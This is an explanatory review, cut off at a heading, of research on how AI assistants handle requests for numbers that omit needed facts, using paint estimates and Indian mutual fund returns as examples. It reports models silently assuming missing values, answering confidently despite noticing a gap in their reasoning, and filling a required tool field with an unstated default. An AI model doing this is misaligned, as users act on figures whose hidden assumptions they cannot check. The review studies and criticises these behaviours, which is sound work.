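# Stating Assumptions or Asking First When a Request for a Number Leaves Something Out

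## What is missing when someone asks an assistant for a number?

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini how much paint to buy, what return to expect on savings, or how long a loan will take to repay. Often the request leaves out a fact needed for the calculation. The assistant can ask for it, assume a value and say so, work out several cases, or assume a value without saying so and give a single figure. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in search, school mathematics and customer service, and much less in household estimates. Household estimates are still a good place to start, because anyone can check the arithmetic.

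Take the question "How much paint do I need for my bedroom?" The formula behind the answer is short:

litres = number of coats × area to paint ÷ area that one litre covers

Each quantity on the right is a *parameter*, a quantity or condition on which the answer depends. The user has supplied none of them. If the room measures 4 by 3 metres and is 2.4 metres high, the walls have an area of 14 × 2.4 = 33.6 square metres. One coat of a paint that covers 12 square metres a litre takes 2.8 litres. Two coats of a paint that covers 10 square metres a litre take 6.7 litres, or 9.1 litres if the 12 square metres of ceiling are painted too.

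The largest figure is more than three times the smallest, though all the values behind them are plausible. Dulux sells one paint that it says needs one coat and another that needs two. Community RePaint, a British scheme that passes on leftover paint, gives a coverage of 12 square metres per litre for its own product, while Homebase's *Paint Calculator* uses 10.

| Parameter | Values compared | Effect on the answer |
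|---|---|---|
| Coats | one or two | × 2 |
| Ceiling | left out or included | × 1.36 |
| Coverage | 12 or 10 m² a litre | × 1.2 |
| Door and window | 3 m² subtracted or ignored | × 1.1 |
| Room size | 3 by 3 m or 5 by 4 m, walls only | × 1.5 |

The first three effects multiply to 3.26, which accounts for the whole difference between 2.8 litres and 9.1. The last row is a reminder that the room size of 4 by 3 metres is also a default. The user mentioned a bedroom but gave no measurements, so every figure above depends on an assumed size. The coverage row also understates the problem somewhat. Choice, an Australian consumer organisation, reports that most makers claim up to 16 square metres a litre and some claim as little as eight to 10. The answer at eight is double the answer at 16.

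A *material parameter* is one whose plausible values change the answer by more than the user can tolerate. That tolerance depends on what the user wants to do with the number. Someone who buys paint in 5-litre tins needs two tins whether the job takes 6.7 litres without the ceiling or 9.1 litres with it, so the ceiling is not material to that purchase (if it gets the same paint). The number of coats is material, because one coat takes only one tin. Parameters that are not material alone can be material together. Two coats on the walls take two tins in both a 3 by 3 metre room and a 5 by 4 metre room, but the larger room takes three if the ceiling is painted too.

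Paint sellers leave values out too. Dulux's quick estimate for a 4 by 4 metre room is about 5 litres, but it doesn't state the number of coats. Which?, the British consumer organisation, says a smaller room, 3.5 by 4 metres, needs at least eight litres. If the walls are 2.4 metres high, that is enough for roughly two coats at Which?'s coverage figure of 10 square metres a litre. Five litres would be enough for two coats of the larger room only at about 15 square metres a litre, near the top of what makers claim. Dulux may have meant one generous coat, but a reader can't tell. Homebase's calculator avoids this problem with a form that has boxes for the walls, the doors and windows, and the number of coats, with two recommended. The coverage figure is printed underneath.

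### Why people leave things out

A chat has no boxes to fill in, and people type into it as they would talk. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) describes talk as a cooperative activity in which each speaker gives as much information as the purpose requires and no more, just as someone helping to mend a car should hand over exactly four screws when asked for four. How much information is required depends on what the listener already knows. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) uses the term *common ground* for the knowledge and assumptions that two people share and know they share. The paint question is nearly complete when put to a decorator standing in the bedroom, but an assistant can't see the room, even though the same wording feels just as natural to the person typing it.

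Clark and Brennan add that speakers try to minimize the work both sides do together rather than perfect their first sentence. Saying something incomplete and letting the partner help repair it often takes less effort. On this account, a bare request for a number is a reasonable way to start, provided the partner helps repair it.

Besides politeness and economy, some users leave details out because they don't know which ones matter. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) notes that a user may not know what information the model lacks or what the task requires. Someone who has never painted a room may not realise that dark colours and fresh plaster take extra coats, so asking them "How many coats?" is not much help on its own. A decorator's client who forgot to mention the ceiling can answer a question about it at once.

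There is some direct evidence of what people omit, but it comes from research queries rather than everyday calculations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches the literature and writes a report. They picked out the conversations in which the user rephrased the query after seeing an answer, and compared the first version with the last. In 176 of 203 pairs, the last version included information missing from the first. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked limits such as a period or a place, 37% lacked the precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer (some lacked more than one). These results don't show how often people leave things out in general, because the study selected users who had found something to fix, but they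 do suggest that seeing an answer helps people notice what they should have said.

### Missing facts and competing readings

The paint question is an *underspecified request* because its aim is clear but it omits a fact needed to answer it. With an *ambiguous request*, the user could be asking for any of two or more different things. "How long will my loan take?" could mean how many weeks the bank will take to approve the loan or how many years the borrower will take to repay it. The *intended reading* is the one the user had in mind. When a program plays the user, as often happens in benchmarks, the intended reading is the one the designers assigned to that program.

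The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) illustrates the difference with a speaker who has three sisters and says they are going to visit "one of my sisters". The listener doesn't know which sister, but the phrase has only one meaning.

Li and colleagues make the distinction exact by splitting the work into two stages. The solver first turns the request into a set of variables, the constraints that link them, and a target variable, and then works out the target. Ambiguity arises in the first stage, when one sentence yields several possible problems, each of which may be solvable. Underspecification arises in the second, when there is one problem but the known values do not determine the target. In their example, Janet had some eggs and ate one. This gives *y* = *x*₀ − *x*₁ with *x*₁ = 1, and *y* cannot be calculated without *x*₀, the number of eggs she started with. A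 *sufficient set* is a set of variables whose values would settle the target, and an efficient questioner looks for the smallest one. Janet's problem needs only *x*₀, while the bedroom needs the area to paint, the number of coats and the coverage.

This definition is all or nothing, which suits school problems better than estimates. There is no sensible default for the missing value in the problem about Janet's eggs, but bedrooms have typical sizes, so an assistant can always estimate the paint. What matters then is how far off the estimate might be. Materiality therefore matters as well as underspecification, because a request can be strictly underspecified even when no missing value would change what the user buys.

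The ceiling is better treated as a missing parameter, although one could say that "my bedroom" has two readings, with and without it. The encyclopedia has a similar example in an order for filet mignon, which leaves open whether the meat should come cooked or raw. A diner who gets it raw will protest that this is not what he meant, but "filet mignon" means the same thing in a restaurant as at a butcher's.

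Missing facts are also harder to notice than ambiguity. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that ambiguity tends to be apparent, because the competing readings are there in the request. Nothing in the paint question suggests that the number of coats matters. To notice the gap, a model has to work out the formula and check which values are missing, and it can skip that step by assuming values and answering with confidence. In their logic puzzles with two missing facts, models underestimated the number missing about four times as often as they overestimated it.

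A correct answer doesn't prove that the request was complete, either. Huang and colleagues gave one open-weight model medical exam questions with only part of the patient's information. It still chose the right option in 58 to 69% of cases, compared with 86 to 91% when it had all the information. Guessing is easier on a multiple-choice question than on a request for litres of paint, but the model's correct guesses looked the same as answers based on enough information.

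Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, use the terms differently, calling a question underspecified whenever its interpretation needs further context. A question about "the Giants" counts because it could mean the football or the baseball team. Using a model as the classifier, they found such questions in about 16% of one standard question set and 53% of another. Those percentages include both questions with competing readings and questions with missing facts.

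### Who has the missing fact

Asking the user makes sense only if the user has the answer. The user knows the size of the room and whether the ceiling will be painted. The paint's coverage is on the tin or the product page, so an assistant with web access can look it up once it knows the product. Nobody knows in advance how much paint will be spilled, so Homebase suggests 10% extra.

In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system to separate what the user knows from what an assistant can check. In their airline example, a customer wants a later flight. An assistant that only asks questions asks for a ticket number it could have looked up. One that only checks records books the wrong flight because it doesn't know what the customer means by "later". Their system generates several interpretations of the customer's goal and estimates what the assistant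 would do next under each. If the interpretations lead to different actions, the assistant asks the customer. If they broadly agree but the next action is still uncertain within each one, it checks the records. Asking comes first because what to look up may depend on the reply, just as the coverage figure depends on which paint the user has chosen.

In one analysis of customer-service conversations, 89.1% of 19,022 cases of missing information concerned facts about the world and 10.9% concerned facts about the user. An airline has nearly everything in a database, but household estimates depend on facts that no database holds, such as the size of the user's bedroom, so the split for them is probably very different.

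The system chooses between asking, checking and acting, and has no separate option for facts that neither the user nor any record can supply. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a question for an unclear request and retrieval or deferral for an unknown fact, but also treats some uncertainty as irreducible. Investment returns over twenty years are an example. Asking "What return do you expect?" only makes the user guess, so it is more honest to give a range. £10,000 grows to about £18,000 at 3% a year and about £39,000 at 7%.

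Many ordinary estimates mix all of these. *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (Kalyan, Kumar et al., 2021) collects Fermi problems, questions that can only be answered approximately because exact calculation is impractical or impossible. One of them is "How big of an emergency fund do I need?" The user knows their monthly bills, published figures give the price of a new boiler, and nobody knows which things will break.

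Another of their problems asks how many litres of water a school uses in a week. The model solution multiplies 516 students by 18 litres a day by seven days and gets 65,016 litres. But most schools open five days a week, which would make the total 46,440 litres. A reader can catch the seven-day assumption because the solution lists the facts it uses.

### What the assistant can do

For the bedroom, the possible responses look like this:

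| Response | Sample |
|---|---|
| Silent default | "You need about 7 litres." |
| Stated assumption | "About 7 litres, assuming a 4 by 3 metre room, two coats and no ceiling." |
| Conditional answer | "For the walls of a 4 by 3 metre room, 3.4 litres for one coat or 6.7 for two." |
| Clarifying question | "How big is the room, and are you painting the ceiling?" |
| Answer plus question | "About 7 litres for two coats on the walls of a 4 by 3 metre room. Are you painting the ceiling too?" |
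| Declining | "I can't give a figure without the room's measurements." |

A *silent default* is a value or reading that the assistant adopts for a missing parameter without telling the user. A *stated assumption* is a value that the assistant names so that the user can correct it. A *conditional answer* gives a separate result for each plausible value, and a *clarifying question* asks the user for the missing parameter or the intended reading. A question delays the answer, a conditional answer takes longer to read, and a wrong value that the user doesn't catch can lead to a wasted trip to the shop.

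An assistant may silently assume a missing detail because it didn't notice the gap, or because it noticed and chose not to ask. Wen and colleagues checked for these separately in research agents. The agents often failed to recognise that a query lacked something, and when they did recognise it, they often went ahead without asking. A user who reads "about 7 litres" can't tell whether the assistant overlooked the number of coats or considered it without saying so.

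Conditional answers get unwieldy quickly. Two values each for coats, ceiling and coverage make eight cases, even before room size is considered. A usable answer has to vary the parameter that matters most and state the rest as assumptions. The sample in the table does this, except that it omits coverage, which is easy to do. *MTRAG-UN* (2026), a benchmark of conversations in which a model answers from a set of documents, has a rule of thumb for such cases. With two or three options, the model should give a short answer for each; with four to eight, it should only list them; and with more, it should ask an open question. In every case, the reply ends by asking the user which one they meant.

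Models differ in whether they ask first. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when asked how to limit a child's tablet use automatically, Claude asked which device the child had, while GPT gave instructions for several devices without asking. A parent with the tablet in hand could answer Claude's question in a word, but one who is at work and unsure which tablet is at home might prefer GPT's list.

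## How often do assistants ask, state an assumption or stay silent?

Researchers have measured how often assistants ask for missing information, mostly with factual questions, research queries and mathematics problems. When nobody told the models they could ask, they asked a clarifying question in response to anywhere from under 1% to about a third of incomplete requests. Much of that variation seems to come from how clearly the wording shows that something is missing.

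### Questions with more than one reading

In *Knowing but Not Showing* (May 2026), Su and Cardie tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen family on 1,000 factual questions from AmbigQA, a dataset that marks which questions have more than one reading. Of these questions, 575 were ambiguous. A typical one is "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?", because the American and British air dates differ. Another model judged whether each reply contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

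On the ambiguous questions, each of the six OpenAI models asked for clarification in at most 0.7% of replies. Claude Haiku had the highest rate, 4.9% (the main text gives the version as 3.5, but an appendix table lists 4.5). It also asked about 5.4% of the *unambiguous* questions, so its asking had little to do with ambiguity. Adding retrieved Wikipedia passages to the prompt roughly halved Haiku's rate on ambiguous questions, to 2.4%, and cut Claude Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat supporting passages as a cue that the question is answerable, even when the passages don't show which reading the user meant.

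The same models did much better when the prompt told them to judge whether a question was ambiguous. GPT-4o flagged 80.3% of the ambiguous questions, although it had asked about only 0.5% of them. This is the gap between "knowing" and "showing" in the paper's title. But GPT-4o also flagged 61.9% of the clear questions, so its judgments were less reliable than the 80.3% suggests. GPT-4 made the opposite error and flagged only 15% of the ambiguous questions. A model that flags most questions as ambiguous would annoy its users if it asked about every one it flagged.

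Two features of the scoring limit what we can conclude from the low rates. The scoring had no category for a stated assumption, so "In the US, it started in March" would count the same as a bare date. The judge's labels were also slightly inconsistent. For GPT-4.1 on ambiguous questions, the judge found an answer in 99.5% of replies, a question in 0.3% and a refusal in none, yet it marked only 91.7% as containing only an answer, when its instructions implied about 99%. With errors of that size, the true ask rates could be several points higher, but asking would still be rare.

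### Newer models and more ordinary requests

All ten of those models date from 2025 or earlier. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in November 2026 on real requests sent to a commercial assistant. More than half of 5,000 such requests lacked information that the answer depended on. The seven models ranged from small open-weight ones to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they asked about fewer than 11% of the incomplete requests. Larger models did not clearly ask more. A typical incomplete request asks for a laptop recommendation without giving a budget or purpose, which is much closer to the paint question than a television schedule is. Their benchmark also sorts a model's first reply only into asking and answering, so a model would get no credit for naming its assumptions.

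*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure, from five open-weight models queried at the end of May 2026. The researchers took 142 factual questions and removed the person or thing each one was about. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked (or occasionally declined) in 33.7% of the 710 replies, with little difference between them. Only 27 replies (4%) gave an answer and also stated an assumption or noted that something was missing. The other 444 (63%) answered as though the question were complete.

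These models asked much more often than Su and Cardie's, probably because "this chief" refers to someone the user never mentioned, so the sentence looks broken, whereas the MasterChef question looks fine. They did so even though the researchers had prompted them to answer "accurately and concisely" and had turned reasoning off or down to its lowest setting. The study would have recorded almost no questions if the researchers had not corrected the coding in an audit. The two raters had originally marked 238 replies as answers, mostly wrong ones, when the replies only asked a question or declined to answer.

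The answers also gave users little warning that they might be wrong. Removing the referent raised the error rate among attempted answers from 39.1% to 52.0%. But wrong answers to the incomplete questions were about as likely to contain words such as "I think" or "might" as wrong answers to the complete ones (27.3% against 22.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance).

None of this reveals much about stated assumptions in the best current models. The most useful evidence on that is the *AgentHabit* benchmark of September 2026, in which Song and colleagues ran 18 models three times each on 86 everyday tasks. The models could ask a simulated user questions, and a judging model labelled how they handled missing information. Most GPT and Claude models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, tended to state their assumptions, though some of the smaller ones did not. Qwen's and Google's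 models often filled in the missing information without asking or saying so. As one consequence, Song and colleagues describe a traveller who relies on public transport and discovers only after booking a place to stay that the itinerary was based on having a car.

A model that seldom asks questions may still state its assumptions, and a test that records only questions will miss this. Knowing who made a model is only a rough guide to how it behaves, because Claude Opus and Claude Haiku, both made by Anthropic, had quite different profiles across the benchmark's 23 behaviours. Asking the model is no better, because models' descriptions of their usual behaviour matched what they did on only about half of those behaviours.

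### Research agents that ask, assume or carry on

Wen and colleagues' October 2026 study of deep research agents reports percentages for all three outcomes. They took complete research questions from three benchmarks and made them vaguer by removing limits such as time and place, replacing technical terms with generic words, deleting the user's preferences, or doing all of these at once. The agents were GPT-5.4 with search tools and two smaller models trained for research, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch.

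An answer counted as *Ask* if the agent asked the user a question instead of writing its report. It counted as *Assume* if the agent recognised the gap and went ahead on an explicit assumption, and as *Unaware* if the agent showed no sign of noticing the gap. A model labelled the answers, and its labels agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 192. The table gives the results for the questions with everything stripped out.

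| Benchmark | Agent | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| ResearchQA | Tongyi | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| ScholarQA-Bench | GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% |
| ScholarQA-Bench | Tongyi | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% |
| DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
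| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| DeepResearch Bench | Tongyi | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

GPT-5.4 asked far more often than the other two, but mainly when a great deal was missing. When only the limits on scope were removed from the ResearchQA questions, it asked in 1.7% of cases and showed no awareness of the omission in 93.1%. All three agents stated assumptions more often on DeepResearch Bench than on the other benchmarks, so the choice of questions can matter as much as the choice of agent. The *Unaware* column probably underestimates how often users get a silent default, because the labels drew on the agent's reasoning as well as its report, and most users won't read an assumption that appears only in the reasoning.

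The vaguer questions led to much worse answers. A judging model scored each report against the complete question, and GPT-5.4's average on ResearchQA fell from 0.610 to 0.215. On the two benchmarks with separate citation checks, the cited papers supported the agents' claims about as often as they did for the complete questions. A user would see a well-sourced report with little sign that it answered a different question.

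In three of the four kinds of vagueness, the *Assume* answers lost more quality than the *Unaware* ones. The agents chose when to state an assumption, and Wen and colleagues suggest that they may well have noticed the worst gaps most often, so this result doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that 100 questions have a small gap that lowers the score by 5 points and 100 have a large gap that lowers it by 20, whatever the agent writes about the gap. If the agent notices 10 of the small gaps and 50 of the large ones, and states an assumption each time, those answers lose 17.5 points on average and the others lose 10.4. Stating an assumption then appears to lower the score by about seven points, even though it has no effect.

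The paper's examples fit this account. One question asked how methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe atopic dermatitis. Removing "moderate-to-severe" didn't lower DR Tulu's score, because it covered severe cases anyway and got full marks both times. Another question asked how temperature affects the trapping nets of *Duddingtonia flagrans*, a fungus that catches worms. When the question said only "a fungus", the agent explained that it was interpreting "trapping nets" in two related systems, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. No wording could have fixed that answer, because the question no longer named the fungus.

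The scoring also doesn't count the benefit of letting users correct a stated assumption, since each agent wrote one report and nobody replied. A fair comparison would use the same question and assumption in two versions, state the assumption in only one, and let users respond.

### Mathematics problems with a missing fact

Deleting a necessary number from a mathematics problem guarantees that the problem is incomplete, because it no longer has a single answer. In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) built 823 such problems by having a model remove one premise from a complete problem. In one, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre, and the question is how long a hallway is. The model had removed the fact that the robot crosses the hallway in 90 seconds.

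When given only a problem with a missing fact, five reasoning models from early 2025 asked for the fact in about 25% of cases, with a range from 19% to 34%. When also told they could ask if they needed information, they asked in about 50% of cases and tried to solve the other problems, even though those had no solution. With this instruction, they questioned at most 8% of the complete problems.

The researchers could read the reasoning of two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. In roughly a fifth to a quarter of the cases where these models failed to ask, they had recognised in their reasoning that a question was needed. In one case, the model concluded that asking for more details was best, drafted the question, and then answered ±2 anyway. In about three quarters of the failures, the models tried to get around the gap in their reasoning, for example by guessing the missing premise.

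### Knowing which question to ask

An assistant that decides to ask must also choose the right question. In *QuestBench* (March 2025), Li and colleagues tested this choice alone by giving models an incomplete problem and a list of possible questions. On school mathematics, leading models chose correctly more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's o1-preview reached 98% when the problems were written as equations. But no model exceeded 50% on logic and planning puzzles.

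Being able to solve the complete logic puzzle did not help models much in choosing what to ask. GPT-4o picked the right question for 27.4% of all the puzzles and for 27.4% of those it could solve once it had the missing fact. In school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right question in 91% of the word problems, whereas Claude 3.7, a later model, asked unprompted in only 23 to 34% of the missing-premise problems. The second set was harder, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that the models could often have identified the missing fact if prompted to look for it.

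Most everyday estimates lack several facts at once. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang and colleagues, August 2026) goes further than *QuestBench* by testing models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on problems with up to four missing facts. When asked how many facts a logic puzzle lacked, the models called it complete only 0.6% of the time, but every puzzle lacked at least one fact, and four of the six answer options implied that something was missing. Naming the missing facts was much harder. No model found the right pair in more than 40% of the puzzles with two missing facts, or the right three in more than 20% of those with three. Telling the models how many facts to look for helped only a little.

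In conversation, the models often stopped asking questions too soon, which did more harm than asking a bad first question and then a useful one. For 12 of 14 models, conversations that recovered in this way ended with enough information about as often as those that began well, to within five percentage points. On school equation problems that the models otherwise solved reliably, limiting them to one question at a time often led them to ask too few and then guess.

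A decorator who asked for the size of the bedroom but then ordered paint for one coat without checking would make the same mistake. An ask rate doesn't capture this, because a reply that asks about the room but leaves out the number of coats still counts as asking.

### How far these rates carry over to everyday estimates

None of these percentages comes from a set of requests like "How much paint do I need for my bedroom?" The nearest example is a single question that Huang, Qin and colleagues use as an illustration. Someone says their living room is 6 metres long and asks how many 60-centimetre tiles they need, but doesn't give the width. Five models replied as follows.

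| Model | Reply | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Asked for the width | Clarifying question |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 tiles if the room is square, 50 if it is 3 m wide; asked for the width | Conditional answer plus question |
| Qwen3 | 100 tiles, assuming a square room | Stated assumption |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 tiles, assuming the user meant one row | Stated assumption |
| Claude 3.7 | 10 tiles "to cover the 6-meter length" | Silent default |

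Ten tiles would cover a strip only 60 centimetres wide, while a room 4 metres wide needs about 67. Assuming a single row is a poor choice whether or not the model states it, but a user who reads DeepSeek-R1's reply can at least see what went wrong. The paper classes only o3-mini as asking for information and the other four models as making assumptions, which hides most of the differences between them. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) uses separate categories for silent invention, explicit assumptions, abstentions, conditional answers and questions in its 274 missing-premise problems.

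Results from mathematics problems probably overstate how often an assistant would ask about paint, because a missing room size has a plausible default, unlike most deleted premises. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026), which trains models on similar problems, acknowledges that deleting conditions from mathematics datasets covers only a narrow range of missing information and that the results may not extend beyond arithmetic-style problems. The one-in-three rate for "this chief" is probably too high as well, since nothing in the paint question looks wrong. The rate of under 11% on real requests to an assistant is a better guide to how often it would ask, though it covers requests ranging from creative writing to advice and isn't specific to estimates.

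Models answer everyday questions less well when users leave out details. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) collected 653 questions with photographs from Korean online forums, including one that showed a fitting left in a ceiling and asked, in effect, "How do I remove this?" Rewriting the questions to spell out what the user meant raised models' scores by 8 to 22 points. For GPT-5, the rewriting helped more than web search did (9.6 points against 7.6). Part of the gain may come from the rewrites' descriptions of the photographs, which left less for the models to identify from the images. The study did not count how often models asked about missing details, so it doesn't show how assistants handle them.

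The everyday tasks in *AgentHabit* are the closest match for stated assumptions, and they suggest that how often assistants state them varies by assistant. A user of one of the larger GPT or Claude models will probably see at least some of the assumptions behind a paint estimate. But a reply that states the room size can count as transparent even if it omits the number of coats, which can double the answer. Studies of mutual-fund questions address this problem more directly by examining the particular values that assistants fill in.

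## Which values do assistants fill in without saying so?

Someone who asks "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?" hasn't said which plan they hold. Indian mutual funds come in two plans with the same holdings. Investors buy the Direct plan without a distributor, while the Regular plan's fees include a distributor's commission, which lowers the return. Over the three years to September 2026, the fund's Direct plan returned 14.72% a year and its Regular plan returned 13.97%, a difference of about Rs 29,300 on an investment of Rs 1 million.

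*Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) opens with this case. The assistant tells a Direct investor "13.97%", which is the correct figure for the Regular plan based on the fund's published prices. Nothing in the reply shows that there was a choice between plans. Yadav and colleagues use the term *frame collapse* for when a model settles on one reading of a question without finding out whether it is the right one or telling the user. Comparing the figure with its source won't catch the problem, because the two agree.

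The plan is only one of the open choices. All five of these returns are correct for the same fund:

| Plan and way of investing | Period | Return a year |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, gains stay in the fund | 3 years | 13.97% |
| Direct, gains stay in the fund | 3 years | 14.72% |
| Regular, with payouts to the investor | 3 years | 15.12% |
| Direct, one lump sum | 5 years | 15.67% |
| Direct, Rs 5,000 a month | 5 years | 13.66% |

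In the opening example, the two plans differ by 0.75 points, which is barely material under the researchers' rule. They count a difference only if it exceeds 5% of the correct figure, or 0.74 points here. The two-point gap between a lump sum and monthly payments matters more.

Across three studies by Yadav and colleagues, how a model interpreted a request depended mostly on the data it had been given. Where the data left something open, models often assumed a common case, such as an investor who lives in India. The researchers came up with this description after seeing their results and haven't tested it on new ones.

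### One figure with an unclear label

The first study used 22 questions about funds, each with one precise and two vague wordings. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B answered them with no data, with a full set of labelled records, or with a single record whose field name didn't make clear what the figure measured. For 14 of the questions, the figure in the single record was not the one the user had asked for. Each model answered all three wordings of those 14 questions, giving 126 answers in each condition. The models got 7 wrong when they had the labelled records and 96 wrong when they had only the unclear record.

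One question was about the net inflow into equity funds, the money investors put in minus the money they took out. The lookup tool returned a field called "growth" with the value 84,955. This was the month's change in the funds' total assets, which also includes market movements. GPT-4.1 gave Rs 84,955 crore (a crore is ten million) as the net inflow, but the real figure was Rs 29,329 crore.

The same mistake can reverse a conclusion. Large-cap funds had returned 8.2%, and the record gave 7.6% for the Nifty 50, an index of large Indian companies. All nine answers said that the funds had beaten the index. But 7.6% left out dividends. The Indian regulator requires funds to use the version of the index with dividends reinvested as a benchmark, and that version had returned 8.9%.

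Clearer field names helped only some of the time. The researchers tried them on three small models, for example by renaming "growth" to say it was a change in assets. When the record was for a different company, fund, plan or method from the one in the question, wrongly labelled answers fell from 42 to 10 of 54. When the record held a quantity closely related to the one the user wanted, such as a change in assets instead of an inflow, they fell only from 59 to 57 of 72. In those cases the models seem to have followed the user's wording over the data's label. The researchers call the overall effect suggestive, not confirmed.

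Rewording the question to name the field it needed made almost no difference either (131 wrong answers of 558 before, 130 after). This is not very surprising for the single-record questions, because a clearer question doesn't help if the only figure available is the wrong one.

The researchers repeated the single-record test on five more models, with three samples from each:

| Model | Wrong, of 126 | Flagged the gap or asked, of 126 |
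|---|---|---|
| The three original models together | 96 | 18 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38 | 88 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99 | 12 |
| Qwen3 8B | 106 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 109 | 12 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 113 | 4 |

GPT-6.1 Sol did far better than the others, but Gemini 3.8 Flash, also a recent model, did no better than the original three. The scoring was strict enough to mark an answer wrong if it correctly said what the figure measured but didn't mention the alternative, so some of these "wrong" answers would have given a careful reader what they needed.

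### Two figures in a table

In the second study, eleven current models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered questions about ten real funds and had all the published prices they needed. Some questions left out the plan, and others left out whether the investor had paid in a lump sum or every month. Each model answered all 148 questions twice, once with the data in a table in the prompt and once with tools for fetching it, for a total of 3,256 answers.

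Of the 713 answers that gave a figure for an open question, 149 (21%) neither named the open choice nor asked about it. Five models gave 140 of those 149 answers: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7, Qwen3.5-122B, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave none.

Those two zeros may be too low. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also recorded what every answer contained, including their own, and the 713 includes only answers on which they agreed. If every answer they disagreed on counted as silent, their own rates could be as high as 10% and 30%, respectively. A third model reread their own disputed answers and found none that silently chose one plan or payment mode, so the true rates are probably near zero.

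All 81 answers that didn't state a payment mode assumed a lump sum, although the user wrote that they "have been investing" since 2021, which sounds much more like regular payments. Models may default to a lump sum because its return is easier to calculate, needing only the first and last price. For the HDFC fund, this assumption also gives a higher return, 15.67% a year instead of 13.66%.

When a request left the plan open, most models gave figures for both plans. The plan in the table's first column came first in 130 of the 145 answers that showed both, and swapping the columns changed which plan came first in 61 of 84 matched pairs of answers. This is a milder problem than choosing a plan without saying so, because the answer labels both figures. The researchers didn't test whether readers act on the first one. But the order can also affect what a model assumes. Grok 4.7 called the Regular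 plan "the standard plan" in 8 of 10 answers that listed it first and in none that listed it second.

### A missing fact about the investor

The third study gave an AI agent tools for looking up an investor's profile, holdings and fund prices, and asked it what the investor would receive, or owe in tax, after selling. One investor lived outside India. For non-residents, the fund withholds 31.2% of the gain on this type of investment before paying out, so the correct payment was Rs 536,350, compared with Rs 552,835 for a resident.

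When the researchers removed the investor's residency from the profile, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the figure for residents in 20 of 20 runs and never mentioned the missing information. Most people who invest in Indian funds presumably live in India, so the model seems to have defaulted to the common case. It entered "resident" even when a tool required the missing residency. A required field, such as the number of coats in a paint calculator, prevents a silent default only if the user fills it in.

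The date can be a missing fact too. GPT-4.1's training data ended before India changed its capital-gains tax in July 2024, and the model applied the old rule. In the second case, the old rule gives a tax bill of Rs 23,516, but the correct bill is Rs 26,145. GPT-4.1 was right in all 5 runs with the current rule in the prompt and in none of the 5 runs without it.

The models sometimes failed to use a decisive fact that was available to them. When the fact was in the records, Gemini 3.1 Pro looked it up in only 2 of 10 runs. Noting in a tool's description that the fact was there didn't help (1 of 10), but requiring the fact did (10 of 10). In one set of 15 runs, the model found every time that the investor was a non-resident, but in 14 of them it still repeated a figure that a tool had calculated for a resident. GPT-4.1 could state the 30% withholding rate when asked, but it quoted the payment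 before tax in 10 of 10 runs. Asking a clarifying question therefore helps only if the assistant uses the reply.

Two newer agents, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, looked up the person's residency without prompting and answered both cases correctly in all 20 runs. Because residency was available in those runs, they aren't directly comparable with the 20 Gemini 3.1 Pro runs in which it was missing. They also don't show whether the newer agents would have mentioned the gap or assumed the person was a resident.

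Yadav and colleagues say their studies show how these failures arise, not how often, so 96 of 126 is not an estimate of how often an assistant will mislead someone about a fund. The third study has only two cases, with as few as five runs of each per condition, and its two main models were chosen because they had failed in earlier trials. AI models did nearly all the coding of answers, though a finance-trained person checked 50 and mostly agreed. The studies all cover one type of product in one country, and nobody counted how often real investors leave out their plan.

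### Country, currency and units

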